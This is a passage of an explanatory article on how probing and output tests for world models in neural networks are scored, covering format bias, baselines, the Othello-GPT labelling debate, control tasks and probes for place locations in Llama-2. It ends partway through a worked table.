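# How tests of world models in language and vision models are scored, and which internal representations the scoring favours

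## What these tests measure and what format bias is

A world model is information inside a system about the state of an environment and how that state changes, which the system can use to predict or act. The state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what can happen next, such as the position on a game board or the street corner where a taxi stands. To test whether neural networks that learn from text, images or video develop world models of space and physics, researchers either read the information out of a network's internal activity or ask the network questions and mark the answers. In both cases, the score depends partly on how well the form in which the network holds its knowledge suits the test. A test has a format bias if it gives different scores to two systems that hold the same information.

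Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) did much to popularise the term "world model" in machine learning. It split a game-playing agent into a large network that learned a compressed model of the game and a small controller that used it to choose actions. Engineers know where the world model is in such an agent because they designed a part for it. Language models have no such part, so any world model they have formed during training, and researchers have to look for it in the activations (the numbers that a network computes internally while processing an input). Researchers do not fully agree on what they are looking for. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the findings so far as mixed and the term as lacking a precise definition.

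Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experimenters can check. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room w into an input α(w), the early layers of the control network turn the input into activations f₁(α(w)), and the later layers turn the activations into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function g recovers from the activations a simplified description of the room, φ(w), such as the robot's place on a floor plan, so that g(f₁(α(w))) ≈ φ(w). To exclude trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function recover this description directly from the camera input or from the motor commands. The definition covers only the state of the room and leaves the effects of actions for later work. The experimenter also has to decide in advance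 which functions count as simple, and that choice can determine whether the network is judged to contain a world model.

### One flat in four forms

A representation is the form in which a system holds information. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) used the example of the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to recognise in Arabic numerals and powers of two are hard, while the reverse is true in binary.

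A small flat can play the same part for space. It is 8 metres wide and 6 metres deep, with four rooms of 4 by 3 metres. On the plan the kitchen is at the bottom left, the hall at the bottom right, the study at the top right and the bedroom at the top left. Doors join the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the study, and the study to the bedroom. The kitchen and the bedroom share a wall, but it has no door. Four systems hold this flat in different forms:

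- Coordinates: the centre of each room and the middle of each door, in metres from the bottom left corner. The kitchen is at (2, 1.5), the hall at (6, 1.5), the study at (6, 4.5) and the bedroom at (2, 4.5).
- Door graph: the three pairs of rooms that have a door between them, and nothing else.
- Relation list: every true statement about left and right. The kitchen and the bedroom are each left of the hall and left of the study, and the list also has the same facts turned round, as right-of.
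- Picture: a grid of 48 one-metre squares. Each square holds one number for its room (1 for kitchen, 2 for hall, 3 for study, 4 for bedroom), and marks on the walls show the doors.

The coordinates and the picture are metric representations, which hold distances, sizes and angles. The door graph is a topological representation, which holds only the connections between places. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* gives the everyday example of the London Tube map, which shows connections but is not to scale.

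Because all the rooms are the same size, anyone with the coordinates could draw the picture, and anyone with the picture could measure the coordinates. Simon (1978), in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, called such a pair informationally equivalent. The two are computationally equivalent only if the same answers also take about the same amount of work to extract from each. Simon's example was a rectangle with two lines drawn across it. To find out whether the lines meet, a system that stores the figure as propositions must prove a theorem, one that stores coordinates must solve two equations, and a person with a drawing can see the answer. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, stressed that the work depends on the operations available for reading the representation as well as on the notation. A test's scoring format affects which of those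 operations are available.

Real systems usually mix these four. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) found that people who explore a new place seem to build a graph labelled with local distances. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) had people navigate an unfamiliar grid by choosing either a direction or the next place. They took the fewest steps when they could switch freely between the two.

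### Two routes to a score

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, store the activations from one layer, and pair each set with the true value of the property. They then fit the probe on some of the pairs and score it on the rest. A linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced, computes only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

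Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, shows that a probe's score depends on the choice of network, the network's training data, the property, the layer, the data for the probe, the type of probe and the measure of success. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature alone can determine whether a probe succeeds. For example, one linear probe for the discs on an Othello board did poorly with the labels "black" and "white" but almost perfectly with "mine" and "yours".

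Marking outputs avoids the need for a probe, but the tester must still decide whether the network gets a text, an image or a video, whether it answers with a letter, a number or a drawing, and how close an answer must be to count as correct. VSI-Bench, a set of questions about filmed rooms, uses both multiple-choice and numerical answers. Some studies combine output marking with probing. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), for example, uses both multiple-choice answers and activations on the same spatial tasks. The scoring format is the full set of choices (input type, readout or answer type, target variable and marking rule) that turns a system's knowledge into a score.

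A probe can find information that the network never uses, such as information left over from earlier processing (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Correct answers do not show how the network arrived at them. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but few people would say that the table has a model of the game.

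### R², chance level and baseline

For quantities such as positions, the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for. Suppose the centre of the study is 2 metres from the left wall in half of a set of flats and 6 metres from it in the other half. Always guessing the mean, 4 metres, is wrong by 2 metres every time, which gives a mean squared error of 4. A probe that predicts 3 metres when the truth is 2, and 5 when it is 6, has a mean squared error of 1, so its R² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, always guessing the mean gives 0, and predictions with a larger mean squared error than that give a negative number.

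For multiple-choice questions, the zero point is the chance level, the expected score from random guessing: 50% with two options, 25% with four. Chance is often too low a standard. If "right" is the correct answer to 70 of 100 left-or-right questions, a program that always answers "right" scores 70%. A network that scores 72% is then 22 points above chance but only 2 points above that program. The program's score is a baseline, the result of a simple method that lacks the knowledge being tested. Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be answered without such comparisons. Researchers compare a probe's score with the score from always giving the most common answer, and with the scores of probes on networks with random weights, from which a probe can still extract a good deal of information. They may also estimate a ceiling, such as human performance.

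### Marking the flat

Suppose we give the four systems four tests. In the first three, they must give the distance in metres between the centres of the kitchen and the study, name the room connected to the kitchen by a door, and say whether the study is left or right of the bedroom. The fourth test is a linear probe for the rooms' coordinates.

A probe needs more than one flat to learn from, so suppose the four rooms are arranged in all 24 possible ways, and in each arrangement the one inner wall without a door can be any of the four. This gives 96 flats, and each system represents all of them in its own form. The table shows the R² of the best linear probe over the 96 flats, averaged over the four rooms and the two coordinates.

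| Form | Distance in metres | Room next door | Left or right | Linear probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 5 m, by calculation | Hall, by matching doors to rooms | Right, by comparing two numbers | 1.00 |
| Door graph | Can only guess | Hall, directly | Can only guess (50%) | 0.00 |
| Relation list | Can only guess | Can only guess (33%) | Right, directly | 0.50 |
| Picture | 5 m, by counting squares and calculating | Hall, by tracing the walls | Right, by locating both rooms | 0.33 |
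| Form that the test favours | Coordinates | Door graph | Relation list | Coordinates |

Some of the low scores are fair because the system lacks the information being tested. The door graph doesn't record distances in metres, so changing the test's format wouldn't help the system report them. In the original flat, the kitchen and the bedroom are three doors apart but their centres are only 3 metres apart, which can't be worked out from the graph. A low score for distance is therefore correct.

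The picture scores only 0.33, even though it holds everything that the coordinates hold, because a linear probe can only multiply the number in each square by a fixed weight and add up the results. No fixed weight can pick out a 3, because a 4 in the same square always counts for more. The score even depends on the arbitrary numbering of the rooms. R² is 0.60 for the kitchen and the bedroom, which have the extreme numbers 1 and 4, but 0.07 for the hall and the study. If the system stores the same picture as four separate layers, one per room, with a 1 wherever that room is and a 0 elsewhere, the linear probe scores 1.00. A probe with one hidden layer also scores 1.00 on the original picture. This is format bias in the strict sense, where systems that hold the same information get different scores because of the scoring format.

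The relation list has the opposite problem, a score that is too high. The list contains no metres, yet the probe recovers every room's distance from the left wall exactly (R² = 1). It recovers nothing about the other coordinate (R² = 0), so the average is 0.50. A room with others to its left must be in the right-hand column, which is centred at 6 metres in all 96 flats. The probe learned such distances from its training examples. The left-right relations are therefore a shortcut, a cue that lets a system score well without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Flats of varying widths would expose it. Multiple-choice questions have shortcuts too. A language model with no access to the plan might well answer that the kitchen is next to the hall, because that is common in homes.

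Together, the bias and the shortcut put two of the systems in the wrong order. The probe ranks the picture below the relation list, even though the picture contains every fact in the list and many more.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the mathematics behind this. Classical information theory assumes unlimited computing power, so an encrypted message carries as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does. The paper's measure counts only the information that a chosen family of prediction methods, V, can use. The information that X gives about Y is then H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise at Y that any method in V achieves without X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value. If V contains only linear predictions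 with a fixed Gaussian spread, the measure equals R² times the variance of Y. A linear probe's R² therefore measures what linear methods can use, not how much information is present. Processing data, for example by splitting the picture into layers, can add usable information about Y, although it can never add information in the classical sense.

A powerful probe may compute the property itself or memorise its training examples, in which case its score reflects the probe more than the network. Belinkov reports that some researchers still argue for the most powerful probe available, on the grounds that it gives the best estimate of the information present. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes unless there is a reason to use a more complex one. They also consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from a low score that a property is absent.

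### Why the scores matter

People use scores like these to judge whether a network has a world model and to predict whether it will cope with situations outside the test. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, examined probing studies that had reached opposite conclusions and traced the conflict to the choice of target variable. A network that only has to count the objects in each box doesn't need to track which object is where, so a probe for the complete state may fail even if the network has kept everything its task requires. They warn against both undue pessimism and excessive optimism. Scoring outputs can also lead to excessive optimism. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found networks that did well on existing tests although the map implicit in their answers was incoherent. Human results give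 the clearest reason to avoid undue pessimism. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), native speakers of eight languages scored 0% on one tier of a text-only spatial test, the same tier on which language models' scores collapsed. The paper attributes this to the limits of verbal working memory.

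## Reading an Othello board from a network's activations

Much of the debate about what probes can show goes back to one small network that predicts moves in Othello. Two teams examined the network and reached different conclusions about how it represents the board because they labelled the discs differently.

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so anyone who has only a list of moves must replay the game to find out who holds which square.

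In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc, and each of its eight layers has 512 activations per move. The training data didn't include the rules or which squares are adjacent. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

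To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations of one layer. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, and it was not much higher on an untrained network with random weights, at about 27%. Probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7% at the seventh layer of the trained network. On the random network, the hidden layer hardly helped (25.4% at best). They concluded that the trained network holds the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

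They also tested whether the network uses this information. They picked a disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's answer for E6 changed to black. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer and let the network finish its prediction. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

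### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc as "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's). They trained linear probes on these labels, and the error rate fell to 0.4%.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Lowest error rate in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
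| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The two studies give different figures for the linear black-or-white probe, but both are close to what a probe would get if it couldn't tell black from white. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about 76.5% of the time. An accuracy of 75% to 80% may therefore reflect almost no information about colour.

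The random-network baseline in the second study is right on only 34% to 37% of squares, which is worse than always answering "empty", so it doesn't set a useful floor for the new labels. The interventions are better evidence. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction, multiplied by a constant, to the activations in each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 they list for the earlier method. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

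### Colour as a product

A simplified example shows why the labels mattered so much. Suppose a network stores two numbers, s and t. For an occupied square, s is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The number t is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If black is coded as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is the product s·t.

| Disc | Player to move | s | t | Colour, s·t |
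|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |
| Yours | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |

A linear probe computes a·s + b·t + c and classifies the square as black if the result is positive and white if it is negative. The results for the two black rows are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The results for the two white rows are −a + b + c and a − b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative. No linear probe can therefore classify all four rows correctly. If the four rows are equally common, the best linear prediction of the colour is always 0, which gives an R² of 0. A degree-2 probe can also put weights on products of two activations, and a weight of 1 on s·t alone gives an R² of 1.

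In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) mixed two numbers, each +1 or −1, into 64 artificial activations. They then trained probes to predict whether the two numbers were equal, that is, whether their product was +1. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, and a degree-2 probe was right every time.

Othello-GPT's activations are more complicated than the two-number example, but the example fits what the two teams found. The nonlinear probes could recover colour, so the activations must contain whose turn it is as well as who owns each disc. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry information from one move to another) that attended only to the current player's moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's. The example also suggests how a linear probe could work with the original labels. If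 Black is always to move, t is constant and colour is simply s. A linear probe for black and white should therefore work if it is trained only on positions with Black to move, and a second probe should work for positions with White to move.

This is format bias caused by the target variable. If a network stored colour and turn directly, a linear probe would instead succeed with "black" and "white" and fail with "mine" and "yours", because s is the product of colour and t. The two networks would contain the same information about the board, since what each stores can be computed from what the other stores.

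Nanda and colleagues call the danger "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher who probes for distance would call the representation nonlinear, while one who probes for squared distance would call it linear. Squared distance might be the more natural choice, since Newton's law uses it.

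### Weak and strong probes

A researcher who doesn't know the right labels in advance could use a stronger probe, as Li and colleagues did. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* why this wasn't convincing. If the activations held only a compressed list of the moves, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could compute the board from that list, and the network would get credit for the probe's work. A linear probe is too weak to do this. Mitchell took the claim seriously only after the linear result, which she and several collaborators then tried and failed to disprove.

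The first study partly answers this objection. The same nonlinear probes did badly on the random network, even though its activations retain some information about the moves. But training might make the list of moves easier to decode without producing a board. The edits to unreachable boards are stronger evidence, because no legal list of moves leads to those boards. It is therefore hard to see how the edits could have worked by replacing one stored list of moves with another.

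Interventions don't fully remove the problem of probe strength. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers first find a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the part of the activations that represents one variable with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm.

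They also showed this in practice. One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights passed 100% of the intervention tests for an algorithm that solves this task, although the models could not solve it. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to pass the tests.

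The Othello interventions still count as evidence despite this result. Sutter and colleagues fitted their maps so that the interventions would succeed, while Li and colleagues fitted their probe only to the board and then checked the moves separately. But a successful intervention is weaker evidence when the map behind it is very flexible, so the single added vector in the second study is the more persuasive result.

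Allowing only linear probes also has a drawback, because relabelling can't always make them work. Lee and colleagues list several features that networks represent in curved forms. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and others place numbers along a spiral. A linear probe can read the two coordinates of a point on the circle, but it can't convert them into a day number from 1 to 7.

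### Control tasks

Researchers who use a strong probe therefore need to measure how much of the score comes from the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to do this for language. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses the activations of a language model called ELMo to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on.

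For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be tagged as a verb and "quickly" as a noun. Training does not teach the language model these tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They trained the same type of probe on both tasks and defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

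A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the control through memorisation. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left the real-task score at 97.2%. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0.

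High selectivity doesn't rule out Mitchell's objection, though, because the control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Working out an Othello position from a list of moves takes calculation. A probe that did this calculation itself could do well on the real board and badly on random labels, which would make it look highly selective.

Other researchers have criticised the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task. The best solution to the control is pure memorisation, so the two tasks aren't very alike. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although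 the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a score on random labels reflects only the probe and not the representation.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead that run to succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the paper's main probes beat this second control. A similar control for Othello could compare boards only with others at the same move number, which would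 usually also keep the player to move the same.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already had the trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, so confident, correct predictions would take almost none. Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

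One way to include it is to send the probe's weights along with the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise cost fewer bits. Another way, the online code, avoids sending the weights:

1. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without using a probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that batch, in exactly the same way.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next batch.
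4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose Alice has to send the states of 1,000 Othello squares, each black, white or empty. Without a probe, each square takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. If a probe needs 100 examples before it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the first 100 squares take 158 bits and the other 900 take 137, for a total of about 295. If it needs 500 examples to reach that probability, the total is about 869 bits. Both probes reach the same accuracy, but sending the squares with the second takes almost three times as many bits.

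Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with this measure. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. By accuracy alone, the layer seems to hold random tags better than real ones. The online code gave the opposite result, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy misordered the two tasks eight times, while description length never did.

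This replaces a pass-or-fail choice between weak and strong probes with a graded score. In the simplified Othello example, a probe that could use products would find colour, but it would also have to learn the product, so colour would probably take more bits than ownership. The score still depends on the form of the representation and on the type of probe that Alice and Bob agree on at the start. The bias is smaller, though, because information in an awkward form now takes more bits instead of counting as missing.

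### Probes that don't depend on coordinates

Lee and Kondor try to derive the right type of probe from a principle. They consider two networks that give identical output scores for every input, where each network computes its scores by a linear readout from its final layer. They prove that, under standard assumptions, an invertible affine map turns one network's final-layer activations into the other's. An affine map replaces the activations h with Ah + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed shift. It can rotate, stretch and move the space of activations, but it can't bend it. Since the two networks behave identically, a family of probes that can detect a property in one should also be able to detect it in the other.

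Their theorem concerns families of continuous probe functions that meet two conditions. First, the family must be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions. Second, applying an invertible affine map to the inputs of any probe in the family must give a probe that is also in the family. The theorem states that, apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only such families are the polynomials of degree at most ℓ, for some whole number ℓ. Linear probes are the case ℓ = 1, and the next larger family is all polynomials of degree at most 2.

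A family of probes that can square single activations but not multiply two different ones fails the second condition. A change of coordinates may turn x² into (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and the family cannot express the 2xy term. Lee and Kondor tested a similar case, a degree-2 probe restricted to 50 chosen terms. After random changes of coordinates, its R² fell to −18.3, while a full degree-2 probe, converted to the new coordinates, gave the same predictions as before.

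The theorem does not show that polynomials are the only legitimate probes. It doesn't apply to neural-network probes with a fixed number of hidden units, like those Li and colleagues used, because they don't form a linear space: the sum of two networks with 10 hidden units each generally needs 20. With bias terms, these probes also meet the second condition, because the first layer can absorb any affine change. The argument from identical outputs holds exactly only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers, which researchers often probe, may have different symmetries.

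Full degree-2 probes are also large. For 512 activations, they need 131,841 coefficients per output, compared with 513 for a linear probe. Lee and Kondor's main practical alternative is a rank-1 probe, which multiplies two linear readouts and so has the same form as s·t. Rank-1 probes don't form a linear space either, since the sum of two products usually can't be written as one product, so here too the theorem is only a guide.

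They tested these probes on subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of small language models. A subject and verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is again a product of two features. They trained separate linear probes on the subject and the verb, then combined the scores in different ways. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct pair above a random incorrect one, where 50% is chance. In the three models, a linear combination scored 73.3%, 74.0% and 75.5%, while the rank-1 product scored 90.1%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

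The full degree-2 probe, which can express everything the rank-1 product can, gained only 8.6 to 11.7 points because it overfitted its training data. A more expressive probe can thus score lower even when the information is present. The size of the gain may not be typical, since Lee and Kondor chose agreement for being a degree-2 property.

### Later work on Othello networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples, and found that different models had learned very similar board features. Matching without labels makes the results less dependent on a researcher's choice of labels. But all the models learned from the same kind of move lists, so some of the similarity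 could come from the lists rather than from representing a board.

Othello-GPT may not always need its representation of the board to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right, which suggests that it can also find moves without the full board. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions in these positions, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both methods.

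Mitchell also describes a 2024 study in which student researchers looked at individual neurons in Othello-GPT and found many narrow rules, each for a small part of the board. One neuron responded when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied, and it marked B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Single rules were sometimes wrong or contradicted each other, but together they nearly always gave the right board. A network with one general rule for flipping discs could get the same probe score as these special cases. The difference would matter on a 10 by 10 board, where Mitchell doubts that the special cases would carry over.

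## Reading the locations of places from a language model

A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, whereas the training text of a general language model covers geography only in scattered sentences that mention places. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, nevertheless tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

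"Language Models Represent Space and Time" collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, ran each name through the model and stored the activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe, fitted by ridge regression, then predicted latitude and longitude from these activations. Ridge regression picks the weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty limits memorisation, which is a risk when each name has 4,096 to 8,192 activations.

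On places outside the probe's training data, R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. The same method predicted the year of death of historical figures with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised R² on the world's places by at most 0.02, so the choice between linear and nonlinear probes hardly matters here, although it mattered a lot for Othello.

Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text before the place name. Asking for the latitude and longitude made little difference to the score, which suggests that the model retrieves a location whether or not the prompt includes a request for one. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it less. They concluded that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have the basic ingredients of a world model, though not a model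 of causes and change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but not the conclusion, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

Gurnee and Tegmark worried, more specifically, that the network might only have a separate feature for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan". A probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The probe would then have learned the map from its training labels rather than from the network.

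### Word vectors as a baseline

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors instead of a language model. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each place by the average of the vectors for the words in its name and kept the original places, data split and type of probe. R² was 0.50, 0.56 or 0.59 for location, depending on the set of word vectors, and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

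Locations can be read from word vectors because place names occur near different words in different regions. In Barenholtz's data, the vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and those of southern places to "dengue". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assume that P_ij = P_i·P_j·C(d_ij), where P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other, P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies, and C depends only on the distance d_ij between the two places. For evenly spaced places, they prove that the main components of the word vectors vary like long waves across the map. A linear probe can add a few of these waves to approximate latitude and longitude, and its squared error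 roughly halves each time the number of components quadruples. Real places aren't evenly spaced, but Karkada and colleagues found similar gradual patterns for the US states in word vectors and in language models.

Simple statistics can contain a good deal of a map, so "superficial statistics" and "a map" are not mutually exclusive. The baseline is still needed to measure what Llama-2 adds, because Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes anything that an equally simple function could recover from the input. The average of Llama-2-7B's input vectors for a name, before any processing, already gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so only the rise from these values to 0.88 needs explaining.

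Part of the rise could come from working out which place a name refers to. For example, London in Ontario and London in England have the same word vector. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. The table compares the representations on places that have an article vector. The within-country correlation measures how well the predictions order places inside the same country.

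| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Within-country correlation (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

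The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on R², but are only half as accurate by median error. R² squares the errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can cancel out a large gain in precision everywhere else. Pythia probably makes more of these large errors because it has to infer each place from its name, while the article vectors are already linked to the right place.

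Llama-2-7B leads on every measure in the table, and the lead is too large to be chance. Barenholtz estimates its R² advantage over the article vectors at 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.24. The article vectors, however, have two advantages over Llama-2. Each vector already belongs to one entity, so there is no ambiguous name to resolve, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can support such scores, not as a fair competitor. The largest model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, so nobody has yet shown how much of the 70-billion-parameter model's score the same baseline would account for.

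### What a pooled R² rewards

The R² values above pool places from all countries. To see how much of such a score depends on the country alone, Barenholtz built a predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts that country's average coordinates. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's, although it gives Marseille and Paris the same coordinates.

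In a small example of how this happens, two countries lie along an east–west line and have three cities each. The table gives the cities' true positions in degrees and the predictions of three imaginary probes.

| City | True position | Country average | Reversed order | Shifted countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| West 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| West 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
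| East 1 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 70 |
| East 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 80 |
| East 3 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| **Pooled R²** | | **0.97** | **0.90** | **0.65** |
| **Within-country correlation** | | **0** | **−1** | **1** |

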